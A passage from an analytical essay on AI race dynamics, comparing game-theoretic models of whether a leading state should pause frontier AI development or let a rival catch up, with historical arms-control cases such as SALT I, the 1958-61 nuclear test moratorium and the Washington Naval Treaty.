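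A smaller gap can also make a mutual pause easier. At parity, both states can be content to pause once *C* exceeds 1.6, but with a gap of 0.2, *C* must exceed 3.6, because a follower that would probably lose anyway risks little by racing. If *C* is 2, only the leader pauses at a gap of 0.2, and both states race at a gap of 0.1. At parity, they may race or pause, depending on what each expects of the other. A pause that ended when the follower had closed only half the gap could therefore leave both states more inclined to race than a longer pause or no pause would.

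Subversion corresponds to a leader that pauses while the follower carries on. At a gap of 0.2, this raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Since only the winner can lose control, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent of 38 percent, or just under 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. A government that cared mainly about the rivalry would not accept such an increase in its rival's chance of winning, and in the model the leader pauses only if it considers losing control bad enough.

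The thresholds fall if the states have less to gain from winning or are less certain what superintelligence requires. If winning is worth 30 percent less relative to losing safely, both can be content to pause at parity once *C* exceeds 0.8, half the earlier figure. Doubling their uncertainty has almost the same effect. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, and point to expert letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. But the official American actions they cite predate Trump's return to office, and his administration's statements since then suggest it worries more about losing the lead.

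### How much risk a pause removes

Gan models the lead and the danger on the same timeline. Each month of his 18-month path from automated coding to superhuman experts carries some chance of catastrophe, both from using capable systems and from training stronger ones. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers at every later stage. A year of research at the normal rate cuts later danger by almost two-thirds.

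In Gan's scenario, the leader's own work carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that three-quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the last three months. He presents his results as illustrations, not estimates of the real risk. The table compares the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world under different policies. In the middle column, the danger ends everywhere when the first country reaches the final milestone. In the last column, it continues until both countries reach it.

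| Policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger continues until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% | No figure given |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
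| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader does AI research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |

If the danger ends when the first country arrives, a leader with a twelve-month lead can cut the risk from 80 to 29 percent by pausing for all twelve months. The risk falls only a little further if the follower pauses too, because most of the danger in a race comes from the leader. The follower's cooperation matters more for a longer pause, because a leader pausing alone would fall behind after twelve months. If both countries paused for 24 months, the risk would fall to 7 percent.

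A longer lead helps in the same way. If better security halved the speed at which the follower absorbs the leader's work, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the risk would fall from 29 percent to 18. Part of that drop would come from the follower being less advanced. But if the leader pauses for a year and does no safety research, the risk falls only to 71 percent.

These results depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once the first developer reaches the milestone. He suggests that the winner might end it through some defensive intervention, such as using its systems to stop dangerous work elsewhere, but he doesn't derive this. If the follower carries on to the same milestone, a unilateral pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the leader's caution doesn't make the follower careful. The follower also learns about safety half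 as fast as the leader in the main version. If it learned equally fast, the risk after the leader's pause would be 62 percent. If it kept its slower research but adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk would be 47 percent. In that case, sharing safety research would do far more good than preserving a lead.

The starting level of risk also matters, because a pause can remove much less danger when that level is low. If the leader's own work at full speed carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a race would carry a 28 percent chance instead of 80 percent.

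In this model, some rules that make the leader safer increase the global risk. Without a follower, a monthly cap on risk would reduce the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and using only older AI models for research would reduce it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, global risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the cap and 87 percent under the older-models rule. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, so the follower narrows the gap when every month is dangerous. The follower also has weaker safety knowledge, and its contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the cap and 36 under the older-models rule.

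This finding also holds only if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues until both countries finish, the cap leaves the risk at 99 percent, the same as in a race, and the rule on older models lowers it to 97 percent. In that case, slowing the leader doesn't prolong the danger, because the leader's finishing first would not have ended it.

The best time to pause may be earlier than just before the final step, the timing Alexander's Surgical Pause might suggest. In Gan's 18-month version, the leader does best by pausing at the start, as soon as AI can automate coding, because the knowledge it gains then protects every later stage. If the same progress takes 36 months, the leader does best to wait almost 15 months, and the risk falls from 87 percent to 49. These results support saving some of the lead until AI can automate coding. They do not support halting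 today if that is still some way off, because Gan does not test a pause years earlier.

A leader can also become safer without using up its lead. In one of Gan's runs, the leader raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, taking all of the increase from compute that would otherwise serve customers. Capability research continues at full speed, so the follower gets no closer than it would in a race. If the danger ends with the first arrival, the risk falls from 80 to 57 percent, but the leading companies lose sales.

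## Whether an agreement holds better between near equals

A leader can pause alone for about as long as its rival would need to catch up. To pause longer without falling behind, it needs the rival to stop too, and the rival will stop only if it prefers keeping an agreement to breaking it. Supporters of parity argue that near equals can reach such an agreement more easily, so letting the rival catch up first would make a lasting pause more likely.

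The argument that an agreement holds better between near equals is convincing for the follower, because a mutual pause denies it abilities that its rival already has. The wider the gap, the worse the deal is for the follower and the more it could gain by staying out or cheating. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower far behind is also harder to persuade to join.

A leader far ahead may see little reason to sign. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tradeoff, which it credits to the economist Thomas Schelling, between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best terms. A state that expects to win can hold out for better terms, but a mutual pause already offers it good ones because it can keep its lead without racing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) counts advantage among the main reasons to negotiate, alongside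 disarmament and stability. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, add that even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost.

A wide gap therefore gives the leader a reason to offer a mutual pause and the follower a reason to refuse it. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling at the leader's level, the follower can accept easily, but the leader has to give up its lead before it learns whether the follower will stop there.

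Near equals would give up about the same amount by pausing. They would also be about equally tempted to cheat, but the temptation could be strong for both.

### A leader that waits for its rival

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits may strike at any time, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

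In the pacing strategy, the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then stops until either the threshold or its rival catches up. The follower goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader. After that, if the firms are above the threshold, they both wait for it to reach them, then advance with it at speed *g*. This strategy resembles a capability-threshold pause whose ceiling rises as safety research progresses.

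Starting level and on the threshold, the firms earn at least as much by pacing together as by racing together if

λ_eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks with its rival's capability. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Racing firms advance 1 − *g* faster than pacing ones, so the right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. On the left, λ_eff is the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing rate does.

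In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and λ_eff is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.5, so the condition holds. If the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.345 for racing together.

Even so, the firms may race. If a firm slows down but its rival never does, the firm gives up profit growth and gets no restraint in return. Racing therefore remains stable until λ_eff exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example. When λ_eff is between 0.5 and 1, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to, and race otherwise.

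The same problem arises for a leader deciding whether to wait, because its choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead. If it slows down until the follower is level and the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race again and gets 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing from the start. If the follower slows down once it is level, the leader gets 0.370.

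It also depends on how much of a lead the leader must give up, as Fudenberg and Koh's formulas show:

| Leader's initial lead | Value of waiting, if the follower then paces | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |

A leader with a small lead does better by waiting, but one that is 0.3 ahead does slightly better by racing on, because the follower takes so long to arrive. This is the best formal support for the parity argument, although the model assumes that a lead brings higher profits and never final victory. But even level firms race if both are already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety research would take too long and leave existing systems dangerous in the meantime.

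### What rivals can see

In the analysis so far, each firm sees immediately what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of a rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that has promised to pace can then race unnoticed, and its rival will respond too late to undo the resulting lead.

If the effective hazard is below the lower limit, 0.5 in the example, pacing is unstable however short the delay. At or above the upper limit of 1, pacing can survive any delay. Between the limits, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the formulas give a longest workable delay of about 0.61 of the time a racing firm takes to advance by one unit. A cheat could gain a lead of 0.30 during that delay.

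This counts against ChinaTalk's suggestion to delay releases so that China has less to copy. China would also know less about what American companies had built, and would have more reason to suspect them of breaking a promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in the firms, which Anthropic has already promised to accept. Evaluators can shorten the delay in detecting a broken promise only if the rival trusts their reports, and Beijing may not trust American evaluators.

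Precise monitoring also has a drawback if stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), finds that when monitoring is very noisy, news that one firm has stopped arrives too late for the other to follow, and both may race until disaster. With precise monitoring, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. Two equal states could delay for the same reason, whereas a ceiling at the leader's level at least settles who stops first.

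An extreme form of equality would remove the temptation to go faster. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) follows three competing companies along the same 18-month path from automated coding. If each published every finding immediately, none could win by going faster, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set and take about 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 percent. States that are merely level lack this protection because either can still pull ahead in secret.

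### Monitoring that deters and that both sides will pay for

Gan asks when two countries would keep a mutual pause even though each could advance in secret. A country's payoff depends on what both do:

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These numbers combine the value of survival (1), the value of controlling the technology (4), the costs of developing AI or of pausing, and the chance of catastrophe, which is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. When both countries make the same choice, each expects half of the control. Gan chose these values as an illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control.

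Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring can change this if the other state discovers a secret advance in time. That state then restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the cheat also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, the cheat can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. It would get the same by keeping the agreement, so any higher chance of being caught deters it.

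How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time the victim has before it loses its position. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would uncover a continuing secret programme. A window of *w* months requires a rate of at least 0.383 / *w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the rate, and cooperating raises it by 1.5, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. Both conditions can be met only if the window is at least 6.9 months long.

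The later in the pause a secret programme starts, the faster it can catch up, because both countries stop improving their systems but keep adding compute. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, and less than half as long if it started two years later.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
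|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the countries would get less from a monitored pause than the 1.0 they get from racing. The capability gap has not changed, so anyone tracking only the gap would miss the growing danger.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation would never start. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, cooperation would become more valuable and last until month 25.5. All these dates are far short of the five-year pause in the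 AI Futures Project's *Plan A*.

Monitoring just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable on average might also not satisfy a government, because an actual attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month. Each would have to give up 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

Gan also tests the agreement under the much higher risks from his model of the race, in which racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A race can be so dangerous that both countries want a pause but neither can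 enforce it.

### Less time to respond

Enforcement is harder between equals in most of Gan's examples, because a leader well ahead has more time to respond before the follower catches up. If the follower in the main example had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it started six months behind. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for, though they could at least begin if monitoring cost half as much.

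A case closer to China's actual compute lies between these two. With Gan's somewhat stronger follower, which catches up in 9.1 months, the agreement ends at month 8.0 instead of month 18.9.

These cases change the follower's compute and leave it six months behind in capability. When capability is equal too, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. If being ahead were enough to win, no monitoring could deter it. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be before it was decisive, in months of full-speed progress:

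| Lead that would be decisive between equals | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

In the last row, equal countries keep their agreement longer than the unequal countries in the main example. This happens whenever a decisive lead is longer than about 15.5 months, so Gan's result against parity depends on small leads being worth a lot.

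It also depends on his use of a different test for each country. In the main example, a follower succeeds when it reaches the leader's old level, while the leader has a fixed window of 12 months. Suppose instead that either country had to get 12 months ahead. Two equal countries would each need 12 months of progress. If one country were six months ahead, it would need only six more, while its rival would need 18. An agreement has to restrain the country that can break out sooner, so by this test a gap makes the agreement weaker.

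How long an agreement lasts also depends on what each side expects from a renewed race. If the leader would get 55 percent of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the agreement in the main example ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. This effect on the follower, which is the one the parity argument describes, counteracts the extra time that a lead provides. Gan does not connect the two effects, so his model cannot show what size of gap would be best.

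A ceiling would close the gap in capability but not the gap in compute, a case Gan's table does not include. Suppose China had a sixteenth of American compute and reached the ceiling after a year, and that a lead of 12 months' progress would be decisive. By Gan's equations, a secret programme would then need about 19 months to gain that lead in China but only seven in the United States, so the United States would be harder to deter. If both countries expected equal shares from a renewed race, the agreement would last until month 12.4, less than two weeks after China reached the ceiling.

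The United States would probably expect more than half, though, and would then gain less by cheating. If it expected 60 percent, the agreement would last until about month 25 under the same equations. China would have more reason to cheat but would need much longer to do it. So equal capability can support an agreement when compute is unequal, if the country best able to break out is fairly content with its position.

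### Promises that a change in power undermines

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in explaining war. Fighting destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is usually a division that both would prefer to war. James Fearon gave three reasons why states may still fail to agree: they have private information that they may misrepresent, the object of the dispute is hard to divide, or they cannot commit to keeping a bargain. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over things that are hard to divide are really commitment problems, and that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of failure to commit.

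Suppose a declining state would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance next year, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If it fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, of the prize each year, for a total of 1.28 over two years. If it waits, the rising state can offer it the whole prize this year but will concede only 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, next year, for a total of 1.16. The declining state therefore fights. If its chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, waiting would give it 1.48, and the two states could avoid war.

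The rising state would gladly promise to be generous later, but both sides know it will have no reason to keep its word. As Powell explains, the stronger state therefore uses its power while it still has it.

A ceiling could create this problem, because the agreement itself shifts power. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where whoever gained the territory would also be stronger in the next dispute. China would have to promise to stop once it reached the American level, which is when it would be best placed to continue. If the United States doubted that promise, it might refuse to pause, or try to damage Chinese data centres while it was still ahead.

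An American government that could resume training at any time would be in a better position than Powell's declining state, which can stop its decline only by fighting. The American government could instead restart its companies' training, and would lose far less by doing so than by going to war. It could let China advance for some months and restart only if China seemed likely to pass the ceiling. It would therefore have much less reason to act early, as long as restarting later would still work.

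Whether a right to resume would work depends on the response window and on how long the pause has lasted. In Gan's calculations, a leader that restarts after three years finishes first only if the follower is very weak. Restarting could also be slow, because companies might have moved staff and chips to other work, and officials might argue for months about whether the evidence of a Chinese breach was good enough. If a government would hesitate to use its right to resume, that right protects it less than Gan's model assumes.

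The right to resume also makes the American promise less believable. China, held at the ceiling, would face a rival with far more compute that could leave the agreement at any time. In Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the rising state's guarantee becomes worthless, but here China would have reason to doubt the leader's guarantee too. China might secretly pass the ceiling as insurance. Gan also notes that, unlike in Powell's cases, the visible balance stays fixed during a mutual pause while each side's hidden ability to break out grows.

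### When inspection is itself a danger

Better monitoring would ease all of these problems, but inspection can make a state less safe. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their model, an agreement has to make one state's weapons visible enough for the other to notice cheating, without revealing so much that the other could use the information to win a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, even though both states would be better off with an agreement.

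They find this in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had no banned weapons programme to hide, but its obstruction kept the inspections from reassuring other governments and contributed to the 2003 invasion.

The great powers had the same difficulty between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained inferior. The most successful agreement of the period limited only capital ships, the largest warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

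Inspectors in an AI data centre could learn where its power and cooling equipment is, which would help an attacker. They might also learn how a company trains its models. Leaked training methods are a greater danger to a leader, because they would help a follower catch up, so inspection should be easier to accept between equals. The risk of attack would remain, and might even grow, because a small advantage from inspection could be enough to put one equal ahead of the other.

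Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out the danger, while Coe and Vaynman treat the financial cost as negligible and count only the danger. If a country faced both, it would accept less monitoring than in Gan's example, and the agreement would end sooner.

Domestic politics may matter as much as the balance between the countries. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, as one path to arms control. If she is right, countries that wait for parity could miss a chance to reach an agreement while they are still unequal.

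### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in what a lead is worth and in what happens during a pause.

| | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Gan | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lead brings | Higher profits for as long as it lasts | Control of the technology, once it is decisive | A better chance of winning the race |
| Top speed after a pause | Same as before | Higher, because compute has grown | Not modelled |
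| What each side sees | Everything, at once or after a fixed delay | A breach, if monitoring finds it in time | Not modelled |
| Effect of a smaller gap | The leader is more willing to wait | Usually less time to respond | The follower is more willing to pause, but a race may also persist |

The firms Fudenberg and Koh describe can safely be close competitors because one that falls slightly behind loses only some profit. Being close is more dangerous for the countries Gan describes, because whichever one breaks out successfully takes control. Governments that expect AI to bring steady economic and military gains are more like the firms, while those that expect one side to win outright are more like Gan's countries. American officials who speak of an arms race that the country "cannot lose" seem to expect an outright winner. For them, a narrow gap would make an agreement harder to keep, however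 valuable AI turns out to be.

Negotiators can change the growth of compute more easily than these beliefs. Gan's window shrinks only because both countries keep adding chips while they pause. If they stopped, the window would stay at about 12 months, and the agreement in his main example could continue as long as the other conditions held. The countries would have to limit chip production or new data centres as well as training, and verify those limits. Like capital ships, very large data centres may be hard to hide from spies and satellites, but smaller ones would be easier to conceal.

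## Past cases in which a leading state held back

No state has stopped its AI development while a rival caught up, but leading states have held back in other fields. The United States agreed in 1922 to stop building battleships, suspended nuclear tests together with the Soviet Union in 1958, stopped adding land-based nuclear missiles in the late 1960s, and restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research in 2001. These cases show whether the follower closed the gap and, where the rivals had an agreement, how long it lasted.

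### American missiles and the Soviet build-up

In 1967 the United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and then stopped adding them. The Soviet Union had fewer than half as many but was building quickly. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, part of the Pentagon's official history, traces the Soviet build-up to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when superior American forces compelled Moscow to back down.

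| Year | American ICBM launchers | Soviet ICBM launchers | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 18 | | |
| 1961 | 63 | 50 | | |
| 1962 | 294 | 75 | | |
| 1963 | 424 | 100 | | |
| 1964 | 834 | 200 | | |
| 1965 | 854 | 270 | | |
| 1966 | 904 | 300 | | |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 460 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 800 | 4,200 | 1,100 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,050 | 4,200 | 1,350 |
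| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,300 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,510 | 4,700 | 2,100 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,550 | 5,700 | 2,500 |

The launcher figures come from *The Strategic Rocket Forces*, a page on the hobby site Russian Warrior, but official estimates are close to them. An American estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian gives 205 to 235 Soviet launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972) counted 1,527 in late May 1972. The warhead figures are Pentagon estimates, which also cover submarines and bombers. Norris and Cochran reprint them in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) and explain why their own estimates are higher for both sides.

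The Soviet Union closed a gap of almost 600 launchers in about two years. In 1967 it had 460 launchers, a total the United States had passed soon after its 1963 count, so it was nearly four years behind. Gan's equation does not allow a follower to catch up in about half the time it was behind, because the follower only slows down once the leader has stopped. Soviet construction sped up, from 160 new launchers in the year to 1967 to 340 in the next. At the earlier pace, catching up would have taken almost four years. Silos take time to build, so many of those finished in 1968 were probably started before the American total levelled off, and the acceleration need not have been a response to American restraint.

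The Soviet Union kept building launchers after it reached parity with the United States. By May 1972, before any agreement required it to stop, it had 45 percent more launchers than the United States and was building another 91.

The United States had frozen only its number of launchers. In late 1967 it announced the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), a new technology that lets one missile carry warheads to several targets. Its lead over the Soviet Union in warheads shrank from 3,500 in 1967 to 2,200 at the end of 1970, then grew to 6,000 by mid-1975. The Soviet Union thus overtook the United States in launchers but fell further behind in warheads.

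### What the Soviet Union accepted in 1972

In January 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on strategic nuclear forces. The Soviet Union, with about a quarter as many ICBM launchers, refused because the United States was ahead, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*. In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was willing to talk, but FAS's *SALT 1* reports that attempts to begin talks failed. In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked for talks to start on 30 September. Soviet forces then invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the talks, as American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* recounts.

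President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the resulting agreements, known as SALT I, in May 1972. One was the Interim Agreement, which set limits on missile launchers that the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
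| Submarine launch tubes, upper limit | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Neither side could start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 or convert launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones. Each side could go above its starting level of submarine tubes only by dismantling older launchers. The agreement did not limit warheads, bombers or the modernisation of existing missiles. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a "holding action" to allow time for further negotiations. The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two defensive sites, with 100 interceptors per site.

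The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* uses SALT to argue that Chinese companies might agree to slow down. It claims that the Soviets were slightly behind in delivery systems when early talks began, and preferred a freeze that locked in a small American advantage to a race they could lose badly. The claim that they were slightly behind is roughly right for ICBMs. When Gromyko asked for talks, the Soviet Union had about 800 launchers to America's 1,054. But it kept building for four more years, and the freeze it finally signed, SALT I, locked in a Soviet lead in launchers. It was still far behind in warheads, which the agreement did not limit. The Soviet Union therefore did not accept a freeze on the measure in which it trailed.

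The sequence fits the argument that a follower will not agree to limits until it is nearly equal. It also suggests that a leader may be unwilling to negotiate away its lead until that lead is already shrinking. But according to an encyclopedia article, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, two other obstacles had also disappeared by 1968. Relations had improved after the Cuban crisis, and spy satellites had made on-site inspection unnecessary. Since all three changes came within a few years, the case cannot show whether parity alone would have been enough for an agreement.

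### The American reaction to unequal ceilings

The Interim Agreement balanced a Soviet advantage in launchers against an American advantage in technology, but it did nothing to keep the American advantage from eroding. The Pentagon soon worried about Soviet *throw weight*, the load that a missile can carry. If the Soviet Union fitted its large missiles with accurate multiple warheads, a couple of hundred of those missiles might destroy the American land-based Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

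American officials disagreed about the danger. The OSD Historical Office reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered such an attack extremely unlikely and the Air Force thought the threat grossly overdrawn. Analysts at the National Security Council noted that American submarines could still retaliate. American negotiators nevertheless entered the next round in November 1972 demanding equal totals of missiles and bombers. They considered totals of 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level) and about 1,500. The Soviet level would have been easiest to negotiate, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, doubted that Congress would pay for the American build-up needed to reach it.

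In August 1974 Kissinger suggested another unequal trade, in which the Soviets could have more launchers overall if the United States could have more launchers with multiple warheads. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger immediately rejected the idea because he thought the lead in warheads was worthless without greater accuracy and throw weight.

The alarm grew although the United States stayed ahead in total warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. It adds that American forces were also better able to survive an attack. Critics blamed the agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* disputed the hope that the Soviet Union shared the American view of the dangers of nuclear war and would therefore show restraint.

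*Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, puts more of the blame on Nixon and Kissinger, who gambled that multiple warheads would restore American superiority and misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own. The result, by the Pentagon's figures, was that Soviet warheads doubled from 3,500 to 7,000 between mid-1976 and January 1981, while American warheads rose only from 8,900 to 9,000.

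The Interim Agreement ran for its intended five years. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, thirty years after signing it. Both treaties began near parity, so parity doesn't explain why one lasted longer. The Interim Agreement was meant to be temporary, and its unequal numbers were easy for American critics to attack, while the ABM Treaty set the same limits for both countries.

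### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The moratorium on nuclear tests was closer to a mutual pause. President Dwight Eisenhower offered it on 22 August 1958, and the Soviet Union accepted a week later. Before the moratorium began, the United States carried out a last series of tests in Nevada, which ended on 30 October. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. Britain stopped testing too, while negotiators in Geneva tried to agree on a permanent ban.

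The United States was probably ahead. According to the JFK Library, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would expose how vastly they had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver. The moratorium did not stop either country from building more missiles, and both did.

The informal moratorium on nuclear testing was under pressure from the beginning. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) describes nuclear-weapons establishments pushing hard to resume testing. In the United States, the pressure included demands to test small tactical weapons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). At Geneva, the Soviet Union insisted on a veto over any inspection. By the summer of 1961, some Americans suspected it had secretly resumed testing, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

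On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. By 5 September it had conducted three, and President John F. Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. The first American test, a small one, took place on 15 September. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (quoted in Real Time 1960s). In October the Soviet Union exploded two bombs with estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons.

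During the almost three years of the moratorium, each side gave up what it could have learned from its own tests, but its rival did not test either. The Soviet Union had a further advantage because it chose when to end the moratorium and could prepare while the United States was still observing it. The American series in the Pacific did not start until April 1962, more than seven months after the first Soviet explosion. Some of that delay was Kennedy's choice, since early in 1962 he was still deciding whether to test in the atmosphere. These dates do not measure how much either country learned from its tests, so they cannot show whether the gap between the two countries narrowed.

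Kennedy concluded that a ban on tests was not enough, and at a press conference covered in TIME's *The Atom*, he demanded an inspection system that would also detect preparations for a test. In an AI pause, the equivalent would be inspecting a rival's chips, data and experiments for signs that it was preparing to train a more capable system. Such preparation leaves other states less time to respond to a breach, even if the rival keeps to the agreement until the day it starts training.

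A narrower permanent agreement followed in 1963. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, it banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and another 113 countries have since signed it. It let the nuclear powers keep testing underground, where explosions are hardest to detect from abroad.

### Fixed ranks at sea, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is better evidence than SALT I that a weaker state may accept a freeze while it is behind. The five leading naval powers gave up their building programmes for capital ships and agreed not to build new ones except as replacements. The treaty also fixed how large each replacement fleet could eventually be:

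| Power | Total capital ship tonnage | Share of the American total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who led its delegation, reasoned that the treaty would make the Americans shrink their own fleet, leaving it less of a threat in the Pacific (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). Moderates in Japan also worried about what an arms race would cost. One Japanese supporter, quoted in *Washington Naval Treaty*, thought Japan could not win a naval race with America and called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties". Three-fifths of the American fleet was a good share for Japan, which would have fallen further behind in an open race.

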